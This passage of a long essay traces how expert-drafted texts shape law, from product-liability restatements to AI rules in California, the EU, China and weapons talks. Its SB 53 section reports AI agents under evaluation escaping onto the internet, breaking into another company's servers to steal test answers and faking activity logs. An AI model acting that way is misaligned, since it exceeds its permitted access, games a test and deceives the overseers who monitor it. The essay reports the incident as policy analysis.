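Pushaw, following Priest, attributes the speed of the change mainly to agreement among legal scholars in the late 1950s that businesses should bear the cost of the accidents their products cause. Other historians stress growing sympathy for consumers since the New Deal, or the trial lawyers' association, which in the 1960s ran an exchange for members to share evidence and tactics. These explanations are fairly compatible. Public sympathy had been building for thirty years, so it cannot explain a sudden change in the mid-1960s, and lawyers needed a theory before they could profit from it. The restatement gave cautious judges a finished rule from a conservative and respected body. New Jersey and California had already moved toward strict liability without it, so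 it probably did more to spread the doctrine than to start it.

The business side raised no serious objection in 1964, when the change looked small. Of the 54 examples in the section's comments, 51 involved manufacturing defects, where one item comes off the line worse than the maker intended. Victims of such accidents were usually winning their cases already. But the section never defined "defect", and from the late 1960s courts extended the rule to products that came out exactly as designed. If a court finds a car's design defective, every car of that model is a potential claim, whereas a bad bottle leads to one lawsuit. In the 1970s many courts extended the rule to inadequate warnings as well. Scholars still argue over whether Prosser and his advisers expected any of this, and Pushaw concedes that the text does not settle the question.

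### The reaction

Manufacturers and their insurers turned to the legislatures, which began passing time limits, new defences and caps on damages in the late 1970s. North Carolina, one of the holdouts, banned strict liability in product cases by statute in 1995.

The Institute narrowed its own strict liability rule in 1998. Its third restatement keeps strict liability for manufacturing defects, but a person who claims a design was defective must generally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. This test is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless.

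Courts have not followed the third restatement as readily as the second. In a survey of the states, the defence lawyer Bexis (2010) found that lower courts in Arizona applied the new design rule, but that it would have significantly changed the law in Alaska. Wisconsin's legislature wrote its own statute in 2011, and the state's supreme court later held that it combines elements of both restatements, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin. By 1998 most states had thirty years of their own decisions on the subject, and the Institute could not undo those decisions by revising its text.

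Business groups have also grown more watchful. On its page *American Law Institute*, ATRA, a lobby that campaigns to limit lawsuits, accuses the Institute of using recent restatements to propose new liability. If a future drafter cites forty cases in support of a rule, as Prosser did, such groups will probably check them.

### Civil liability for AI

In October 2024 the American Law Institute's council approved a project on harm caused by AI systems, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Its leaders include Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, leaving defamation, privacy and copyright to other projects.

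The Institute chose to write "principles" rather than a restatement. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, in The ALI Adviser, reports Geistfeld's explanation that there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw that could be usefully restated". Prosser went ahead with the restatement on defective products when he had three clear cases. Calling the newer text "principles" is more honest and lets the drafters address legislatures and regulators as well as judges, but it also makes clear to a court that adopting the text would mean making law.

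The Institute has tried this form on software before, approving its own principles for software contracts in 2009 after UCITA failed. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, seldom allies, jointly objected to a warranty against hidden defects, and judges have rarely cited the text since. That precedent is more discouraging for the AI project than section 402A. The AI project does have one advantage, because software companies can write their own contract terms, whereas a court hearing an injury claim from someone who has no contract with the company has to find a rule elsewhere.

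The old dispute over strict liability has already resumed. The ALI Adviser lists several articles beside the project. One defends negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of large AI models, and another warns that strict liability would make compensation through insurance much more expensive. A third argues for restoring the 1964 rule for products that malfunction, which it says the 1998 restatement wrongly discarded. The Adviser's articles do not necessarily represent the Institute's position.

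The American Law Institute scheduled an online meeting of advisers and members for 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft of its AI principles. No final text has appeared, so it is too early to place the principles on the scale of uptake. The third restatement on products took about six years, and at a similar pace the AI principles would be finished around 2030.

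## AI rules drafted by experts at a government's request

Nobody in government asked the American Law Institute for principles on AI liability, so it will have to persuade judges and legislators with the finished text alone. Other AI experts have worked at the request of people who make or apply the law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, convened a group to write principles for its members. California's governor commissioned a report after vetoing a bill, and the EU's AI Act called for a code of practice to explain some of the duties it imposes.

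### The OECD's definition of an AI system

In 2018 the OECD brought together more than fifty experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. They met four times by February 2019 and proposed principles, which government delegates turned into a formal recommendation. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, with the support of all 36 members and six other countries, but OECD recommendations are not binding. Under the recommendation, AI should benefit people, respect human rights, and be transparent, robust and secure, and the people who build and run it should be accountable.

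A government could endorse these principles without changing any law. The definition of an AI system has had more effect, because any legislature that regulates AI has to define it. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". The U.S. Congress copied the definition almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021.

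Chatbots did not fit this definition well. They write text, which is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision, and nobody fully specifies their objectives. The OECD therefore revised the definition in November 2023. The new version allows a system's objectives to be implicit, adds "content" to the list of outputs, and requires the system to infer from its input how to produce its outputs. A spam filter that has learned from old messages how to recognize junk mail meets this last requirement, but a payroll program that multiplies hours by a fixed wage does not.

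| Text | Objectives | Outputs listed | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Autonomy varies |
| U.S. National AI Initiative Act, 2021 | Human-defined | The same three | Neither mentioned |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | The same three and content | Both vary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | The same four as the OECD in 2023 | Autonomy varies; the system may adapt after release |
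| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | The same four | Both vary |
| Colorado AI act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | The same four | Neither mentioned |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Explicit or implicit | No list | Autonomy varies |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, changed hardly a word of the OECD's revised definition of AI. The EU's lawmakers rearranged the definition but kept nearly all of it. When the OECD adopted the revision, CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that it would probably go into the AI Act. Negotiators agreed on the act a month later.

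The OECD may also have borrowed from the EU. In June 2023, five months before the OECD adopted its revision, the European Parliament voted for a definition that already contained "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". Many of the same governments were involved in both negotiations, so the matching words are better evidence of coordination than of who wrote them first.

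The OECD supplied these legislatures with a definition that their trading partners were also likely to use, which saves companies from classifying their products differently in each market. The legislatures didn't need the OECD to persuade them to regulate AI; the European Commission had proposed its act in 2021. A definition also imposes nothing on anyone until a legislature attaches a duty to it, so it attracts less opposition than most rules.

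Critics can fairly object that the OECD leaves out most of the world, and that large AI companies had seats in its expert group. The OECD answers that unions and civil society had seats too, and that the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019. That is a reasonable defence of the principles, but a weaker defence of the 2023 definition, which came from a committee of government delegates and was then written into the laws of countries that had no vote on it.

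The definition reached step 3 on the scale of uptake in the United States in 2021 and in the EU in 2024. No regulator or court seems to have punished anyone in a case that depended on it. The principles are at step 2 because governments cite them in their national strategies. Some of the principles have counterparts in the Council of Europe's convention, but that treaty also draws on older human rights law.

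### A report in place of a vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, keep the ability to shut them down, and pay for yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but said any law had to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. He asked three academics for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

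Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than sixty responses, and issued the final text in June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report sets out eight principles and takes no position on any bill. Unlike the other texts in this section, it contains no rules for a legislature to copy. Its main idea, "trust but verify", is that companies know the most about their models, so the law should make them disclose what they know, and independent people should be able to check it.

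The group drew much of its argument from history. Tobacco and oil companies knew more about the harm their products did than they told the public, and outside assessment could have exposed this sooner. Some respondents said it was unfair to compare AI companies to tobacco and oil companies, because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. The group kept the comparison and recorded the objection.

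Wiener was working on a smaller bill, SB 53. In July 2025, as *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced, he added disclosure duties based on the report. The bill became much weaker in early September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, fifteen weeks after the report came out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the late cuts and quotes the report beside the matching parts of the bill, so readers can trace most of the recommendations into the law.

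| The report's advice | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety and security practices and the results of tests before release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Kept |
| Developers must report serious incidents, and users may | Both can report to the state's emergency office | Kept |
| Start with a narrow list of incidents, and consider letting agencies widen it | The list is narrow, and agencies have no general power to widen it | Weakened |
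| Oversight should cover models that companies use internally | Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks | Weakened |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks, but not contractors | Weakened |
| Don't define who is covered by company size, or by computing power alone; make the test easy to change | The main duties apply above 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue; a state department can only recommend changes | Weakened |
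| Independent experts should assess the risks | Developers say how they use outside assessors, but need not use any | Dropped as a duty |
| Protect outside researchers who test models | Nothing | Dropped |
| Disclose where training data came from and how people use the model | Nothing, though a 2024 law covers some training data | Dropped |

### Who weakened the advice?

An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The final version requires no audits and caps fines at $1 million per violation. According to the committee's analysis, the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the changes to lobbying by the technology industry. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), describes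 how the late amendments limited who can safely speak up.

Supporters and opponents of the bill both quoted the experts' report. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size, since a small company can build a dangerous model. They had a point, but the legislature ignored it; sparing small companies was popular.

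There were reasons to doubt the panel's independence. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded an AI company, and Cuéllar has since gone to work for Anthropic. The writers had already said that the work was independent and did not represent their institutions, but the changes they made after the public comments are better evidence of their independence. In the final version, they wrote more about models that companies use internally and were more critical of thresholds based on computing power. Industry's main successes came later, in the legislature, and several of them went against the report.

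Newsom had decided on some kind of law before the experts started, and Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as codifying commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. The report's contribution was probably to make disclosure the centre of the law and to give Newsom a respectable reason to sign a bill from Wiener, whose last one he had vetoed. The experts wanted more independent checking than the industry would accept, and they did not get it. One of the report's two lead writers still welcomed the law and co-wrote *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), which calls SB 53 a blueprint for laws that generate evidence about AI.

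### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53, which Newsom said "does a little, not enough", took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, so the company drafts much of the rule that binds it. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes and explains the change. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the state has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

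SB 53 had its first serious test in the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped onto the internet and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local.

Most of the incidents that must be reported under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than fifty people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The agents' conduct came closest to this kind, because they had faked some of their activity logs. But the deception must also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke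 it.

The experts bear some responsibility for this gap. They had advised starting with a narrow list, because too many trivial reports would hide the important ones. They had also suggested letting agencies expand the list as they learned, but the legislature left that out. The September amendments then limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A law meant to gather evidence should also collect reports of near misses, and the state learned of this one because OpenAI chose to publish it.

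Wiener says that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's audits would at least have given outsiders the right to inspect the company regularly. The incident's investigators had only the access OpenAI allowed, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation. At the August hearing, Assembly committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state does not appear to have fined anyone under that law.

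The attack revived some of the advice that the legislature had rejected. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. One creates a class of state-approved auditors and the other creates a register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations by mid-November on compulsory independent checks, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. In early December Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill that would go further and set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

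Some of the report's writers returned to the subject in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which says California should build on SB 53 with better outside evaluation and more information about serious incidents. It also says the law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. That is only partly right for New York. Its legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California's passed SB 53, but the governor later had the text changed to resemble the California law.

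### The threat from Washington

Federal law can override state law. The California report came out while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, as Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* noted. Two weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses lists California's laws among its targets.

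An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that SB 53 conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law. There is still no comprehensive federal law on AI. Congress is a greater threat to SB 53 because it could override the state laws without replacing them, or adopt something like SB 53 nationwide and forbid the states to go further. ARI directed its critique at the second possibility, which would rule out the audits that California officials are now considering.

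The report's advice on disclosure and incident reporting reached step 2 in July 2025, when Wiener rewrote his bill around it, and step 3 that September. Bonta's investigation could take it to step 4. The advice on independent assessment is still at step 2.

### Who wrote the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 55, the makers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act left most of the details to a code of practice. It required the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to have the code ready by May 2025.

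The European Commission appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly a thousand participants could comment on three successive drafts. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect. It has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider, and the chapter on safety and security is for the few with the most advanced models.

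The safety chapter changed considerably during drafting. The first draft, of November 2024, named six systemic risks that companies would have to assess. By the third, in March 2025, four remained on the compulsory list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Large-scale discrimination had moved to an optional list. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested. The final version keeps the four but also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

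The drafters also cut the number of safety commitments from sixteen in the third draft to ten, partly by merging them. They kept the duty to use independent outside evaluators, which a company can avoid only if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or if it cannot find anyone qualified. California's experts asked for a similar duty but did not get it.

Critics disagreed about whom the code favoured. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs while civil society had far less access. Meta complained that the code went well beyond the act. The drafters defended their procedure, which let everyone comment on every draft. The act itself lets the AI Office invite model providers to take part in the drafting and gives civil society a supporting role, which explains the unequal access but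 doesn't show that it was fair. Still, companies did not simply dictate the result, since they would hardly have chosen compulsory outside evaluation for themselves.

### How a statute gives the code legal effect

Articles 53 and 55 of the act let a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until an official European standard exists. A provider that does not follow the code is still bound by the act's duties and must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

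Suppose two companies release equally powerful models, and only one has signed the code. The AI Office asks both how they assessed the risk of cyberattacks. The signatory can show that it followed the steps in the code. The other company must first persuade the office that its own method is good enough. Either company faces the same maximum fine if it failed to assess the risk at all.

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories simpler compliance and more predictable enforcement, focused on whether they keep to the code. The AI Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

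Other AI statutes refer to outside texts in weaker terms than the European clause, under which a company that ignores the code has to justify its alternative before any harm occurs. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it uses national and international standards, so a developer might comply by saying that it considered them and chose its own approach. A 2025 Texas law gives a company a defence in some circumstances if it discovers its own violation and substantially follows the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

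By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies*, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the first list.

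The EU had already written the duties for these models into law when the experts began, but the chairs largely decided how much work those duties would require. "Assess and mitigate" could have meant a short internal memo or months of outside testing.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone yet.

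The attack on Hugging Face embarrassed Europe as well as California. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report. On paper the code is much stricter than SB 53, because it commits signatories to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. OpenAI had signed the code, but it is less clear whether that duty covered models in an internal test, and the Commission's power to fine began only after the attack.

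The code reached step 2 on 1 August 2025, three weeks after publication, when the Commission accepted it as an adequate way to comply. It would reach step 3 if the Commission used its power under the act to give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which the Commission has apparently not done. The duties behind the code are already law. The first sign of step 4 would be a fine against a company that had promised to follow the code but did not.

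## AI laws and treaties drafted outside government

Experts wrote the EU's code of practice under a statute that already provided for it. Others have written entire AI laws and treaties that no government had publicly requested.

### Two bills for China

In August 2023, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published a model AI law for China. DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), calls it an unofficial scholars' draft, though the team wrote it under one of the academy's national research projects. A revision came out within weeks, and Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) describes the revision as support for legislative work. Version 2.0 followed in April 2024, and a third version has since come out.

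The Model Law relies on a negative list, which names the activities that need a permit and leaves the rest open. China has long used such lists to tell foreign investors which industries are closed to them. Suppose a company in Shenzhen has built one AI system to plan deliveries and another to run part of the electricity grid. If grid control is on the list, the company needs a permit from a new National AI Office for the second system but only has to register the first.

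Companies that build foundation models, the large general models that others build products on, would also have to report on their social responsibility. According to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Articles 25 and 50 call for people to keep control of AI even when it operates autonomously. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* still has the permits, the register, and rules on liability and enforcement.

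A rival group published its own bill in March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse of an AI system. It would let companies train models on copyrighted works in most cases, probably the provision Chinese developers would value most. Its strictest duties apply to "critical" AI, such as systems in essential infrastructure.

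Both groups include people with ties to the government. An engineer at a research academy under China's industry ministry co-wrote the rival bill. The drafters of Model Law 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the group included government advisers on AI legislation. If the government asks the same people to help with an official bill, their ideas could enter it without citation, and outsiders would struggle to prove where those ideas came from.

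### What China has enacted so far

China still has no general AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, planned in both 2023 and 2024 to send a bill to the legislature, the National People's Congress. The Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft is public, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

China's government has regulated AI piece by piece instead. A company that offers a chatbot to the public generally has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Since January 2026, Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law has required the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethical oversight and risk prevention, but the article puts no detailed duties on companies.

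The closest equivalent to the scholars' negative list is in China's rules on ethics review. Institutions review their own projects, but outside experts must also check any project on a list of high-risk activities. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the list includes AI that can mobilise public opinion and AI that makes highly autonomous decisions. The Model Law would instead require a government permit for activities on its list. The science ministry published a draft of the review rules for comment in April 2023, four months before the first Model Law, so the idea probably didn't come from the scholars.

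One contributor to DigiChina's forum thought a negative list could strengthen the existing register and security reviews. Those powers may also be one reason the general law has stalled. A regulator that can already keep a chatbot off the market gains little from a new statute, and a National AI Office would take work away from existing agencies.

Both bills are at step 1 on the scale of uptake. The older one is just over three years old, and the subject is still on the legislature's agenda, so either could still succeed. If an official bill included a negative list and a single AI office, that would be good evidence of the drafts' influence, because current Chinese law has neither.

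### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Other authors want to stop the most advanced AI rather than license it. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They noted that many people had called for international control of AI but few had drafted anything concrete.

The most detailed attempt since then is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that agreed to halt progress towards superintelligent AI.

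The main limit is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. Developers could carry out training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. These limits are very low by current standards. The threshold in California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, is a hundred times the level above which MIRI would ban training. By outside estimates, even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵.

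Verification starts with chips because inspectors can count them more easily than they can observe a training run. Each country would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make the chips. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars and, at half their top speed, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 100,000 of them would take less than six hours.

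Counting chips is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, in about four and a half years a training run at MIRI's limit could match one that now takes 10²⁶ operations. Miotti and Wasil proposed that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. MIRI goes further and would ban research into more efficient training, enforced through inspections, interviews of researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

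If a country broke the rules, the others could begin with trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or destroy its AI hardware, even if it had never joined the agreement. This is the legally weakest part of the draft, because a treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, and the UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Members would have to argue that another country's training run was equivalent to an armed attack, or get the Council's approval without a veto from any of its five permanent members, some of which have their own AI companies. But without this threat, a country could avoid the limits by not joining.

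### What is a draft treaty for?

MIRI's team does not expect governments to sign its text as it stands. The team wrote it for governments that had already recognised the danger, and called its thresholds guesses. It said the states involved should draft the real terms, probably in several separate agreements. It also pointed out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty leaves the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

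Such a draft could give officials a text to start from in a crisis, when they might have weeks rather than years to negotiate. Drafting can also expose hard questions early. Anyone who tries to write a treaty pausing AI soon finds that governments would have to forbid some research on algorithms, a detail that a one-line call for a pause leaves out. I think MIRI's draft is more useful for exposing such questions than as a text for a crisis, because its numbers will soon be out of date and a crisis might involve a danger that nobody had planned for.

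Critics doubt that computing is the right thing to limit. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and that the relationship between the two is changing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, responds that a threshold can work as an "initial filter" to find models that deserve closer attention. That is a good reason to audit models above a threshold but a weaker reason to ban them, because auditing a harmless model requires only some time and paperwork from its developer. The review itself proposes a milder treaty, under which models above a threshold would face audits and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

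No government appears to have endorsed or replied to MIRI's draft. The United States had already rejected the general idea in September 2025, two months before the draft came out, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government opposed centralised international control of AI. The draft treaties are at step 1 because other researchers discuss them. MIRI's draft is about a year old and meant for political conditions that do not yet exist, so the lack of government support is weak evidence about its prospects.

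### The Red Cross proposals on autonomous weapons

Proposals on military AI have come much closer to a treaty. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. It also wants governments to restrict the rest, for example by allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature.

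A tank is always a military object, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose, such as carrying soldiers. An autonomous weapon might reach the bus after the soldiers have got off and schoolchildren have got on. The ICRC objects to targeting people for a similar reason, since a soldier can surrender or be wounded before the weapon arrives. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

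Governments discuss these ideas under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. Campaigners commented on each version. Article 36 (2025), a British group, complained that an early text lacked a clear duty for users to understand their weapons and barely dealt with weapons that target people. The table compares two later versions, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) and the July 2026 draft described in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

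| Proposal | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons with unpredictable effects | Bans their use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as existing law requires | Keeps the ban and adds requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| Ban weapons that target people | Missing | Missing |
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | Limits use to "military objects", which the ICRC reads this way | Removed |
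| Keep the weapon under human control | Says that control is "needed" and lists measures states "should" take | Keeps detailed measures |
| Make sure users understand the weapon | States "should" test weapons and train users | Keeps testing, including in realistic conditions |

The ICRC got the general structure it wanted, with some bans and a set of limits on everything else. But most of the bans in the December text repeat existing law. It was already illegal to attack civilians with any weapon, autonomous or not. The more original measures, such as limits on how long a weapon may operate and over what area, are recommendations worded with "should". The ICRC asked for additions so that the text would "not merely restate" the law. It still urged governments to begin treaty negotiations on the basis of the existing text, presumably because it feared that a delay would do more harm than a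 weak starting point.

### Cuts in September, deadlock in November

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a later meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others had weakened. The references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were gone again after only one summer. Some participants had complained at a consultation in January that similar wording was missing from the December text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

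References to ethics and to the design and development of weapons were also removed from the report. A rule on design can stop a manufacturer from building a weapon, rather than only limiting how commanders use it once it exists. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, adds that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

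The remaining text described these weapons, stated that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricted weapons that cannot comply. The force of that statement is disputed. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record that the words "control" and "human judgment" created no new legal standard and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

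By then 76 states supported treaty negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main coalition of campaign groups, wanted the convention's review conference in November to open talks on a new protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker. He works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account fits the news agencies' reports. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" might replace "protocol". On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and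 restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

States have agreed to UN talks that aim to regulate "killer robots" by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, attributes the weak result to Russia, while Løvold also blames the United States. The decision does not commit states to binding rules, and any one state can block a final agreement.

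Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did so and concluded treaties in 1997 and 2008, but Russia, China and the United States joined neither. Consensus within the convention has also sometimes produced a ban. In 1995 its members prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. The ICRC had promoted the idea through meetings of experts. But these lasers had little military value, while armies expect a great deal from autonomous weapons.

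Non-binding agreements have not attracted the sceptics either. More than 60 countries endorsed one such plan on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed its successor, which drew on recommendations from an international commission of experts, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

The principle of human control over autonomous weapons is at step 2, because governments wrote it into a report adopted by consensus. The ban on targeting people has stayed at step 1. This evidence goes back further than the evidence on the Chinese bills or the draft treaties, since campaigners began in 2013 and the ICRC made its proposals in 2021. The slow progress of the weapons proposals is therefore harder to explain by their newness alone.

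### Is there a Tallinn Manual for AI?

No one appears to be publicly drafting a manual devoted to AI and the laws of war, with unanimous rules and a commentary like those in the Tallinn Manual. The closest is the Oslo Manual of 2020, which Dahl edited with the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein. It briefly covers remote and autonomous weapons, among many other subjects.

The CCDCOE, which sponsored the Tallinn Manual, would be an obvious host for a manual on AI. AI was a major subject at its 2026 conference. In *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), a review of the discussions published by the Lieber Institute, the law professor Rain Liivoja says that broad treaty reform in the laws of war is unrealistic for now. He expects the law to develop through operational guidance, national legislation and governments' published positions. A manual could give governments something to react to. Ukraine, for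 example, recently explained its view of what counts as a cyber attack by comparing it with the majority view in the Tallinn Manual.

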